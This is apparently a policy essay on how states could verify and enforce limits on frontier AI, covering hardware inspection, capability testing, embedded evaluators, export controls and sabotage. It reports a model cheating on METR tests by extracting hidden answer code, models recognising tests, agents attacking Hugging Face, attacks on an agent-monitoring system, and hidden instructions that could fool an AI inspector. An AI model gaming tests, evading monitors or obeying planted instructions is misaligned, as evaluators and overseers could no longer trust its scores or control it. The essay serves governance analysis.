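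Inspectors might also need to check that a computer holds no secret data. They can fill its memory with random numbers and then ask for some of them back, because a computer that had kept something else would not have room for them all. Amodo Design, an engineering company, ran early experiments on Nvidia's H200 chips. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey uses these results to estimate that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because its disks are slow, or about 43 minutes without the disks. A full wipe would be practical before a new training run but too disruptive to repeat every day.

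Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed computers. Such a proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. In an earlier test that Cankaya cites, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that speed, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day.

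Cankaya calculates that if an operator with 200,000 chips answering users set aside 100 of them to produce proofs, and no proof failed in a day, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests had broken the rules. For a model 100 times as large, the operator would need about 1,000 chips to give the same assurance. That estimate assumes that the computation needed for proofs will keep growing as slowly as it did in tests on much smaller models. The proofs also use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proofs don't reproduce a chip's calculation exactly. The test covered a model in use, so it provides little evidence of how much computation it would take to prove how a model was trained.

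AI could do some of the inspecting. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's Claude model that used readings such as power, memory use and temperature to judge whether chips were training a model or running one. Cankaya still lists resistance to deliberate deception as an open problem for such inspectors. An operator could, for example, hide instructions to the AI in the data it reads.

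*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This seems plausible for the taps, which resemble equipment that stock exchanges and telephone companies already use. It is less certain for the parts that must withstand a hostile government. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the hard problems were receiving little or no work. They want leading security experts, such as those in intelligence agencies, to try to break the devices before mass production begins.

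### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that even if the devices work, improving them could make agreement harder. He imagines the United States and China having to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. They could still develop AI, but neither would be taken by surprise. As Coe and Vaynman argued about weapons inspections, the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses.

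Daley thinks AI makes this problem worse, because it can extract more information from the same data. A series of reports that a laboratory has stayed within the rules might also show how often it runs large experiments. Records of faulty chips might show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. An analyst could combine either with satellite pictures, job advertisements and data on power use. A rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

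A state that fears spying will share less. Its rival will be less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement will use that doubt to demand more access. These demands increase the first state's fear of spying, and the cycle starts again. Better analysis can make up for some of the missing data, but it also gives the first state a reason to share even less.

This is a plausible account of how talks could fail, but Daley doesn't show that spying would improve faster than inspection. If a new method let inspectors reach the same confidence with half the data, the inspected state might have less to fear, even if each piece of data revealed somewhat more. New START also shows that rivals can settle on a fixed amount of access, at least for a time. Each side accepted 18 inspections a year, although the other must have learned something from visiting its nuclear bases that it could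 use in a war.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Inspectors should receive the evidence of compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Before using an inspection system, the parties would test how much it leaked when inspectors asked many questions or combined the answers with other data. They would also limit how long anyone could keep the information.

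Cankaya's system meets much of this standard. The data stays in the operator's building, and the operator can see everything that leaves. But the hashes show when the servers were busy and roughly how much data they handled, which is the kind of clue that worries Daley. Cankaya also wants inspectors to be able to re-examine old records with better software, because a cheater can't know what future software will detect. An operator might reasonably fear that the same software would find more of its secrets. The inspectors would never hold the records, so the operator could insist on approving each new program, but it might then reject the ones most likely to catch it cheating.

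Daley accepts that filterability can't remove the problem, and he expects his proposals to slow the cycle rather than end it. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it doesn't show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. An agreement on what inspectors may learn doesn't stop intelligence agencies from collecting information elsewhere. Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept, as they did over the test ban.

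Daley also wants the two sides to test monitoring systems together before they negotiate, so that opponents can't invent a new technical objection each time an agreement comes close. He takes the idea from the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too quickly for the same timetable, so he suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

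## Can a treaty limit what AI systems are able to do?

Limiting chips or computation is an indirect way to limit AI. Governments care how much computation went into a model only because it roughly indicates what the model can do, such as break into a power grid or design better AI. A limit on computation has to keep falling as methods improve. A limit on capability, such as a ban on models that can do the work of an AI researcher, wouldn't have to change, because it would apply whether a developer used a million chips or a hundred.

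Negotiators would have to define that work, though. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But someone who believed the 1.3 figure could reasonably deny that the acceleration was dramatic.

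A numerical rule would leave less to argue about. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, gives the example of a treaty that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. How well such a rule worked would depend on how accurately the tests measured what the model can do.

### Three claims behind one score

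An inspector who receives a score has to check that the developer tested the same model it uses or sells, that it ran the test as it described, and that the score reflects what the model can do.

The first claim can be hard to check even when everyone cooperates. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't run the tests it needed to confirm that the final version, which OpenAI released, was secure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

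With confidential computing, the two sides could run an agreed test without exposing the model, which would help with the first two claims. Scher and Thiergart suggest also showing that the code and weights in the test match those in the deployed model. Even perfectly secure chips would not settle the third claim, because they would prove only what score a given model got on a given test.

### Eleven hours or 270

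METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

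Suppose a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Legal |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Banned, though the true figure could be legal |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Banned |

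METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense when testing whether a model can do the assigned work. But a model that breaks into the test to find the answers has also demonstrated a skill, and a treaty meant to prevent dangerous behaviour would have to account for it. The developer would argue for the first row and a rival government for the third.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. Experts can reasonably make such judgements, but a treaty can't turn them into an exact limit.

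The second case involves no cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that AI systems must work out without instructions. The score depends partly on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and records what it has done. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long records, using features OpenAI designed for the model.

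| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a treaty set the limit at 80%, Astra would comply at every setting in one harness and break the rule at every setting in the other, so the treaty would have to specify the harness. The standard harness treats every developer alike but underestimates what customers can do with the model. The other harness is closer to real use, but it relies on features the developer designs, and a developer facing a limit would have a reason to design them badly.

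People also confuse gains from a harness with gains from the model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. A government that wanted to accuse a rival of a sudden leap could make the same comparison on purpose.

Specifying the harness wouldn't give the parties much warning either. With the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. A limit of 50% would have seemed distant when OpenAI released Sol, but the company's next flagship, Astra, would have exceeded it.

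### Why a low score proves so little

A model can become more capable after its initial training. The developer, or anyone else with the weights, can train it further on a narrow subject. When OpenAI published the weights of its open models, it acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune them to remove their safeguards or make them better at causing harm, and that it could not withdraw access.

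Tools can also make an AI system more capable. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, Astra built programs for individual games, including one to solve a maze and another to predict where guards would move.

Users can also give a model more computation, or just better settings. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without further training. The company looked for these settings because the original score seemed too low. Under a treaty limit, a developer would have no reason to look, because a low score would help it comply.

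A high score therefore shows that a model can do at least that much, but a model may score low only because nobody has found the right tools or settings yet. OpenAI tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, which it describes as a way to get an upper bound. However, when Astra used OpenAI's features, it did slightly better on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort than at maximum, so the highest setting doesn't guarantee the highest score. Scher says nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Some models can also recognise tests and may behave differently during them, which weakens the evidence further.

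Capability tests also become less useful once models reach the top scores. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had done so on most of the company's tests of independent work, so it based its finding about the risk from automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR noted in a review. METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. A treaty that relied on capability tests could also end up depending on the opinions of the developer's own staff.

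### Outsiders inside the companies

Government institutes have tested advanced models for several years, though OpenAI has taken part under voluntary agreements. Private evaluators have worked on terms set by the companies. METR, one such evaluator, needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

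In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A treaty that required tests only before release would have the same weakness.

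The two companies have kept their promises to different degrees. The table compares one of OpenAI's four evaluators with the evaluator that has the most access at Anthropic. It draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

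| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Models, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine controls on them |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them like colleagues | Only staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Publication | No approval needed; Anthropic may remove narrow categories, such as customer data | Independent conclusions; OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not for being unfavourable |

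OpenAI's other evaluators have narrow tasks as well. METR will examine misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers study what happens inside models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They may hold a grudge, but one of them saw evaluators negotiating for access during his last week there.

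Evaluators also can't read OpenAI's internal messages, which the critic Sydney Von Arx considers a serious omission. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Anthropic's programme also has problems. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work.

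Evaluators do seem to find more when they have more access. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. But evaluators can't always pass on what they learn. METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that assessment, a broader right than it kept under the October arrangement. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

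METR could say that the evidence was missing and whether its findings depended on it, which helps readers who trust METR. But the Chinese government would have to accept an American nonprofit's judgement of an American company without seeing the best evidence, and the US government would be in the same position if a Chinese institute assessed DeepSeek. Each government could send its own evaluators instead, but they would then see the material that Anthropic removed to keep it from competitors.

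### Twenty-eight ways to check research

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research as well as computation. Scher's June 2026 catalogue lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, including five that would make governments more confident but aren't verification in the usual sense.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants |
| Declared AI organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, signed statements from staff |
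| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, monitoring of what users ask models to do |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Keeping algorithms and powerful models secret |

Whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements would be easy to introduce. American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, which is a precedent for putting auditors inside AI companies. Most checks on what chips are doing still need a lot of development.

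The methods that are ready to use all work mainly by finding people who know about a violation. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people can advance the most powerful AI, a small enough group to watch. But METR thinks AI systems doing research probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Once AI can do the research alone, a secret project will still need computing power but hardly any people, so almost no one will be able to report it.

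Developing new methods may not need much computing power, either. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of those methods. The draft treaty would let anyone own sixteen H100-equivalents without monitoring.

However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger clusters to find out which are useful. Scher therefore wants inspectors, or an AI working for them, to read the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods. Anyone who had secretly found a better method would then struggle to use it in large training runs, where it would matter most. These inspections wouldn't stop a state that also had a large hidden cluster, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

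### A score as an alarm

One of the 28 methods is to test models for capability gains that nobody can explain. Scher thinks such tests can't settle whether somebody has broken the rules, but can show inspectors where to look. This seems the best use for capability tests in a treaty that mainly limits computation. A breach would mean exceeding the limit on computation, and a surprising test score would trigger an inspection.

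Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and restricts research. Six months later, a new model from a declared run performs as well as older models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if training had kept becoming six times as efficient each year, it would have become only about 2.4 times as efficient in six months. The developer might have used undeclared chips or a forbidden method, or it might have found better settings. Inspectors could run the older models with the same settings. If those models improved as much as the new one, the inspectors would have an innocent explanation.

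The tests could also show when the treaty's limits had become outdated. If a permitted training run produced a model with worrying abilities, the parties would have a reason to lower the cap.

An alarm of this kind can tolerate a wide margin of error. If the parties used METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol only to decide whether inspectors should ask for the training records, they could agree to use the highest estimate and accept some unnecessary visits. They would fight over how to count cheating if they used the estimates to decide whether the model was legal. Even with an alarm, they would have to avoid treating a low score as proof of compliance, and the alarm would not detect a model that a state never submitted for testing.

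A developer also has less reason to hide a capable model if a high score leads to an inspection rather than a ban. But a developer that had used a forbidden method would still want a low score, and it would know the model far better than the testers would.

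## What would hold states to an AI agreement once a breach is found?

Finding a breach helps only if the other parties still have time to act. In arms control, a breakout is a dash from permitted activity to the forbidden result before others can respond. Negotiators designed the Iran deal so that a breakout would take at least a year. For AI, a breakout would last from the start of a forbidden training run until the developer had a dangerous model. After that, the other parties could no longer take the model away, because it would be so easy to copy. Sending a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes.

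### How long would the others have?

The parties can gain time by setting the limit well below the level they fear. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and models become dangerous at 10²⁷ (nobody knows the real threshold). A hidden site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would pass the limit in seven hours, but it would need about 290 days to train a dangerous model. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same site would need only about 11 days.

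Governments rarely act that fast. The process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran took 30 days, which was quick by diplomatic standards. A 30-day process would be fast enough in the first case but too slow to help in the second.

A bigger gain from cheating also makes it harder for a government to comply. In the earlier model of repeated dealings, a government that gets 3 a round for complying and 1 a round after cooperation collapses will keep its promise if it gives the next round enough weight. The table shows how much weight is enough.

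| When the others respond | Cheating alone is worth 5 | Cheating alone is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| After one round | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| After three rounds | 0.79 | 0.96 |

If an AI lead were permanent, there would be no later round in which to punish the violator, and under the model even a very patient government would have no reason to comply. The threat of a bad reputation wouldn't help much either. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that reputation would be the main thing holding great powers to an agreement, but notes that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, which is uncertain.

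The others would then have to stop the project before it succeeded. Suppose a successful violator gets 20 in every round from then on, and a violator whose project is stopped gets 1. A state gains by cheating unless the others can stop the project at least 89% of the time. If a violator whose project is stopped also loses its trade, so that it gets −5, the others need to stop the project only 68% of the time.

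One of the main disagreements is about whether a lead in AI would last. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If leads stay that short, a violator will still need its partners later. But in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a state whose AI systems rapidly improved themselves might stay ahead for years or even indefinitely.

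### What each side can withhold

The United States and its allies control most of the equipment and parts for making advanced chips, while China controls several of the materials. Akimitsu measures this concentration with an index that reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800.

| Input | Index | Main suppliers |
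|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 10,000 | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Gallium production | About 9,800 | China |
| Graphite processing | 8,649 | China |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | China |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |

Akimitsu points out that an input such as gallium makes up so little of a product's cost that a higher price barely matters, and the danger is losing the supply altogether. Withholding such materials is therefore well suited to punishing a breach, because the seller gives up little income while the buyer may have to stop production.

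China can stop its own exports, but the United States needs Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies to cooperate, whether through their governments or under American export law.

Neither side's threat would work quickly. A state cut off from new chips could still finish a training run on the ones it had. The shortage would hinder it later, when it wanted to run the model for millions of users or train the next one.

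### The export controls of 2025 and 2026

Both governments have already used these controls against each other. The dates below come mainly from VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

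| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after Washington tightens its chip controls |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes worldwide limits on AI chip exports; in May its successor says it won't enforce them |
| April 2025 | China restricts exports of seven rare earths after Trump announces new tariffs |
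| October 2025 | China widens its rare-earth controls, then Trump and Xi agree on a truce |
| November 2025 | China suspends the minerals ban and the October controls for a year |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | The United States starts reviewing H200 exports case by case |
| 16 November 2026 | The United States announces limits on Chinese companies' use of AI chips in other countries |
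| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China |
| 24 November 2026 | China extends its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027 |

The American permission to sell H200s came with conditions, such as a rule that shipments to China couldn't exceed half of what the seller supplied to American customers. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but about 600,000 more H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't let them in.

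Despite these figures, Chinese companies seem to have wanted the chips, because prices rose sharply. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by late October, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, according to Sen in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*. Beijing gave up a lot of computing power by holding the chips back, which it did because it wanted to depend less on American technology. At 40% of their top speed, the chips in Hong Kong could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven weeks.

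The November rule closes a gap in the older controls, which covered shipments of chips but not their use over the internet. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". MIRI's draft treaty limits clusters by a similar measure of hardware. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts the rule's threshold to about 750 H100s, which is 47 times MIRI's limit. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days.

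The rule adds together data centres that share work, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a project between buildings. It also applies if a data centre starts serving a Chinese customer after the chips arrive. Governments can evidently write exact rules on AI hardware when they want to, though this one still relies on data centres to find out who owns their customers.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The two governments haven't published a text that would let anyone check that claim. A week later China extended its suspension of the minerals ban anyway. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, had argued that reimposing controls on rare earths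 would end the truce (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

### Does using this leverage now leave less for a treaty?

The American controls apply to Chinese companies whatever they do with the chips. If Washington later threatened to cut off China's chips for breaking an AI treaty, the threat would add no new penalty, because Washington would already be withholding them.

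Suppose losing American chips would lower China's payoff by 6 a round, and cheating while the other side complies is worth 20. If China loses the chips only when it cheats, the minimum weight it must give the next round for compliance to be worthwhile falls from 0.89 to 0.68. If it loses them whether or not it cheats, the minimum stays at 0.89. If Chinese factories replace most of the chips and the loss shrinks to 2, the minimum is 0.81.

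The controls encourage that replacement. Trump said so himself on 20 November, warning that if America didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves" (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026). China's control of minerals could weaken too. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. But gallium is a by-product of aluminium ore, so other countries could produce it. Replacing ASML's machines would probably take much longer.

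The leverage also seems likely to last. China's controls helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, so its threat to restore them is now easier to believe. China has only suspended its ban, and could bring it back as soon as the truce failed. A self-enforcing agreement needs this kind of penalty, which a state can restore quickly and the other side can avoid by complying.

The American controls could serve the same purpose if Washington offered to lift them in return for inspections and limits on training. China would then have something to lose by breaking the agreement. But the offer will be worth less each year as China learns to make better chips, and many American officials would object to selling China advanced chips at all.

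### From more inspections to military force

Proposals for responding to a breach range from sending more inspectors to bombing a data centre. Estimates of how quickly each could stop a training run are rough.

| Response | How soon it could stop a training run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More inspections | Days, if the operator has to pause the chips | Doesn't reach hidden sites |
| Remote shutdown | Minutes | A rival could misuse it |
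| Loss of chips, materials or markets | Months or longer | Existing chips keep running |
| Financial sanctions | Months or longer | Great powers can withstand them |
| Cyber sabotage | Hours to weeks | Usually causes only a delay |
| Military attack | Hours | Could start a war |

**More inspections** are the natural first response, because many alarms will come from faulty equipment or honest disagreement. A cheater could draw out the talks with inspectors while it finished training, so a treaty could make the operator pause the disputed chips until inspectors had checked them. The pause would delay an honest operator by a few days and stop a cheater from using the talks to gain time.

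**Remote shutdown** would be much faster. Finke describes proposals in which the parties hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding them. He hopes such a system will exist but doesn't assume it will. A government may fear that its rival would use the keys in an unrelated crisis, or that a hacker would steal them. The parties could limit the keys to large training clusters so that a shutdown wouldn't affect hospitals or banks. They would still need hardware that both sides trusted.

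**Cutting off supplies** is easiest when the seller has other customers. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no overall loss because so many other buyers were waiting (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). So an American threat to stop selling chips is believable, at least while demand stays this high. For the same reason, China can't put much pressure on Washington by refusing to buy them.

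The United States, China and Russia can each veto UN **sanctions**, though the parties could copy the Iran deal's way around the veto. Sanctions would work better against smaller countries. The US Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). If Washington and Beijing made such threats together, few governments would risk hosting a forbidden project. But those governments might reasonably object to rules that the two strongest powers enforced on everyone but themselves.

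**Sabotage and force** are the most controversial responses. MIRI's draft treaty would allow them as a last resort against a project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues give them a much larger role because they think a treaty pausing AI development would fail without the threat of force. Armies want the abilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

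In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each great power expects its rivals to disable any project that could let it dominate them or that could escape human control. A rival would start by spying. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, and later openly attack cooling systems or power plants. Bombing a data centre would be one of the last steps, though they think it probably wouldn't be necessary. They think this standoff already exists, because data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and saboteurs could still get in.

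Sabotage addresses the problem of the permanent lead by stopping a project before it succeeds. But three independent attempts, each with an even chance of working, would stop a project 87.5% of the time, slightly below the 89% needed in the earlier example. Three attempts would be enough if the violator also lost its trade.

The plan depends on knowing what to attack, but a rival may not find a hidden site or be able to tell what a visible one is doing. The plan also lets a rival attack whenever it believes a project poses an unacceptable risk, a standard even vaguer than most treaty rules. A state could use it as an excuse to hold back a successful competitor. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to help separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and argue that fear of sabotage would give states a reason to let inspectors in. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 instead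 left inspectors with less access than before.

Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail on their own, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a government that blames its engineers for a sabotaged run hasn't learned that it will be punished, and one that mistakes an ordinary failure for sabotage may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

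The greatest danger is escalation between nuclear powers. Suppose a strike on a data centre has a 10% chance of starting a war that would do the attacker 500 units of harm, an expected harm of 50. The threat to strike is believable if the rival's project would do the attacker 200 units of harm, but not if it would do only 20. Force might therefore deter an attempt at world domination without deterring the smaller breaches that come first. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres far from cities. These measures should reduce misunderstandings and casualties, but a government whose most important project had just been destroyed might not stop at the agreed step.

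### Leaving instead of cheating

A state can also leave a treaty legally, as the United States left the ABM Treaty. In a July 2026 paper, Finke considers how an AI agreement should end, assuming that NATO members and China have agreed to limit the computation used for training. Finke finds that the exit terms of earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement, mostly cover states that want to leave early, and that none specifies which conditions would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose.

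Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to raise the limit on training. If the parties couldn't agree on the organisation's conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

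Choosing those conditions is hard. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one on purpose, and a lack of accidents under the limits wouldn't prove that larger models were safe. A council of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced far enough, but governments might not accept its decision. Finke therefore leaves the final choice to the parties.

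The fixed end date creates a problem, since everyone would know which round might be the last. If developers expect the agreement to lapse, they can spend its final year preparing for a race. Finke says the limits might have to cover such preparations, which would make the limits harder to enforce.

The notice period has to be short enough for members to respond to a country outside the agreement, and long enough to protect them from a member that leaves. Finke chose four months because no advanced data centre has been built faster. If an outside country started building one, the members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. But a member that already had 100,000 H100s wouldn't need to build anything. It could leave after four months and perform 10²⁶ FLOP in the following month. A longer notice period, such as the two years in the Washington Naval Treaty, would make the other members safer.

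Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Even without the clause, a determined state could claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed, which treaty law allows as grounds for leaving in rare cases, or it could stop complying. A withdrawal clause at least gives that state a reason to announce its plans. The other states could use the notice period to stop its chip supplies and ask what would persuade it to stay.

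### Could an AI agreement enforce itself?

The best argument for a self-enforcing agreement starts from the danger to the cheater, since a state that secretly builds a system it can't control may harm itself as much as its rivals. Suppose a government would gain 20 from cheating if it kept control of the system, but sees a one-in-five chance of losing control, in which case it would lose 60. Cheating is then worth only 4 on average. The weight the government must give the next round in order to comply falls to 0.33, or to 0.69 if the others take three rounds to respond, and most governments could meet that threshold.

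The agreement would also need a limit low enough to give the other states months to respond to a breach. Each side would have to supply the other with something it couldn't soon replace, and would stop supplying it only after a breach. Operators would pause disputed chips immediately, and trade would resume once inspectors confirmed that the breach had ended. If American and Chinese models stayed within a year of each other, neither government could expect one secret training run to decide the contest, and both would still care about their future dealings.

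The strongest objection is that these conditions must all hold at once, and some are already weakening. Better algorithms shorten the time to respond. Both governments are trying to depend less on each other, and the leaders who made the present truce may not be in office to keep it. Much also depends on what each government believes about AI. If the government in the example thought the chance of losing control was one in twenty instead of one in five, cheating would be worth 16, and the weight it needed would rise to 0.87, or 0.95 with a slow response.

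Even a government that took the danger seriously might cheat if it expected its rival to cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a race could accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. The agreement would then be weakest when a lead might soon become permanent, because a government could expect to escape all later punishment by taking the lead and would have the most to fear from falling behind.
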